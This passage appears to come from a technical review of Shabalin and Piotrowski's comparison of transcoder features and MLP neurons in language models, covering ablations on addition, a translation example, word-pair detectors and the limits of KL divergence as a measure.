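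Recurrence across seeds doesn't prove that a feature is faithful either. In Olah's absolute-value example, the loss rewards learning a feature for the repeated data point, so different seeds would probably learn the same wrong feature. Comparing seeds shows which features the data and training method determine, but these may include shared mistakes.

### Does the rest matter to behaviour?

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture isn't relevant to the model's behaviour. Their best evidence is that the larger corrections improved the neurons' FVU without improving KL. The comparison is fair because all the corrections trained on the same objective. It shows that a replacement can reconstruct more of the activations without predicting better, but it doesn't show that the additional structure in transcoders also fails to improve prediction.

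The results of an experiment on addition are less clear-cut. Earlier work had traced two-number addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output. The output directions of 63 closely match those of the addition neurons, and the other 24 match less well.

| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
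|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 24 less similar features | No noticeable change |
| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The researchers regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing them after the other 63 causes a further drop of 45 percentage points. The 24 may act as backups, or make a small contribution that matters only once the main one is gone. Either way, they affect the answer, much as one input of an OR gate does when the other is missing.

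Other features combine neurons into something easier to understand. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons at layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to words that sound like "red", such as "Ted". A TopK transcoder has two features here that don't match any single neuron and whose strongest activations are all on "red". Combinations of four neurons reproduce their output directions with cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78. This is a single example, but both features have an identifiable basis in the MLP.

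Transcoders are most clearly better than neurons at detecting particular word pairs, such as "social security". The test covered 1,500 pairs and used the best single detector for each from the first six layers. With Gemma Scope, the text that activated the chosen feature most strongly contained the right pair 75.6% of the time. This never happened with neurons. The result depends on the transcoder: one for Qwen 3 4B reached 21.7%, and a plain TopK version only 2.6%. On a broader set of 113 classification tasks, neurons did at least as well as transcoders on average for every model tested.

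A feature for a word pair could still be unfaithful. Common pairs repeatedly produce similar activations, and repetition combined with a sparsity penalty led Olah's transcoder to memorise a point. The model may detect the pair with many neurons, in which case a single feature summarises a real computation, or it may not treat the pair as a unit. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain how far the model represents these features.

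Average KL divergence can't settle this because each pair is so rare. The researchers required a pair to appear at least 3,000 times in a billion tokens, or three times per million. For a pair at that minimum, if leaving out its feature added a full nat of KL at every appearance, the average would rise by only 0.000003. Leaving out the features for all 1,500 pairs at that frequency would add 0.0045, compared with KL values of about 1 in the transcoder table. Measuring KL only on tokens where a feature is active, with and without that feature, would show much more directly whether it affects the model's predictions.
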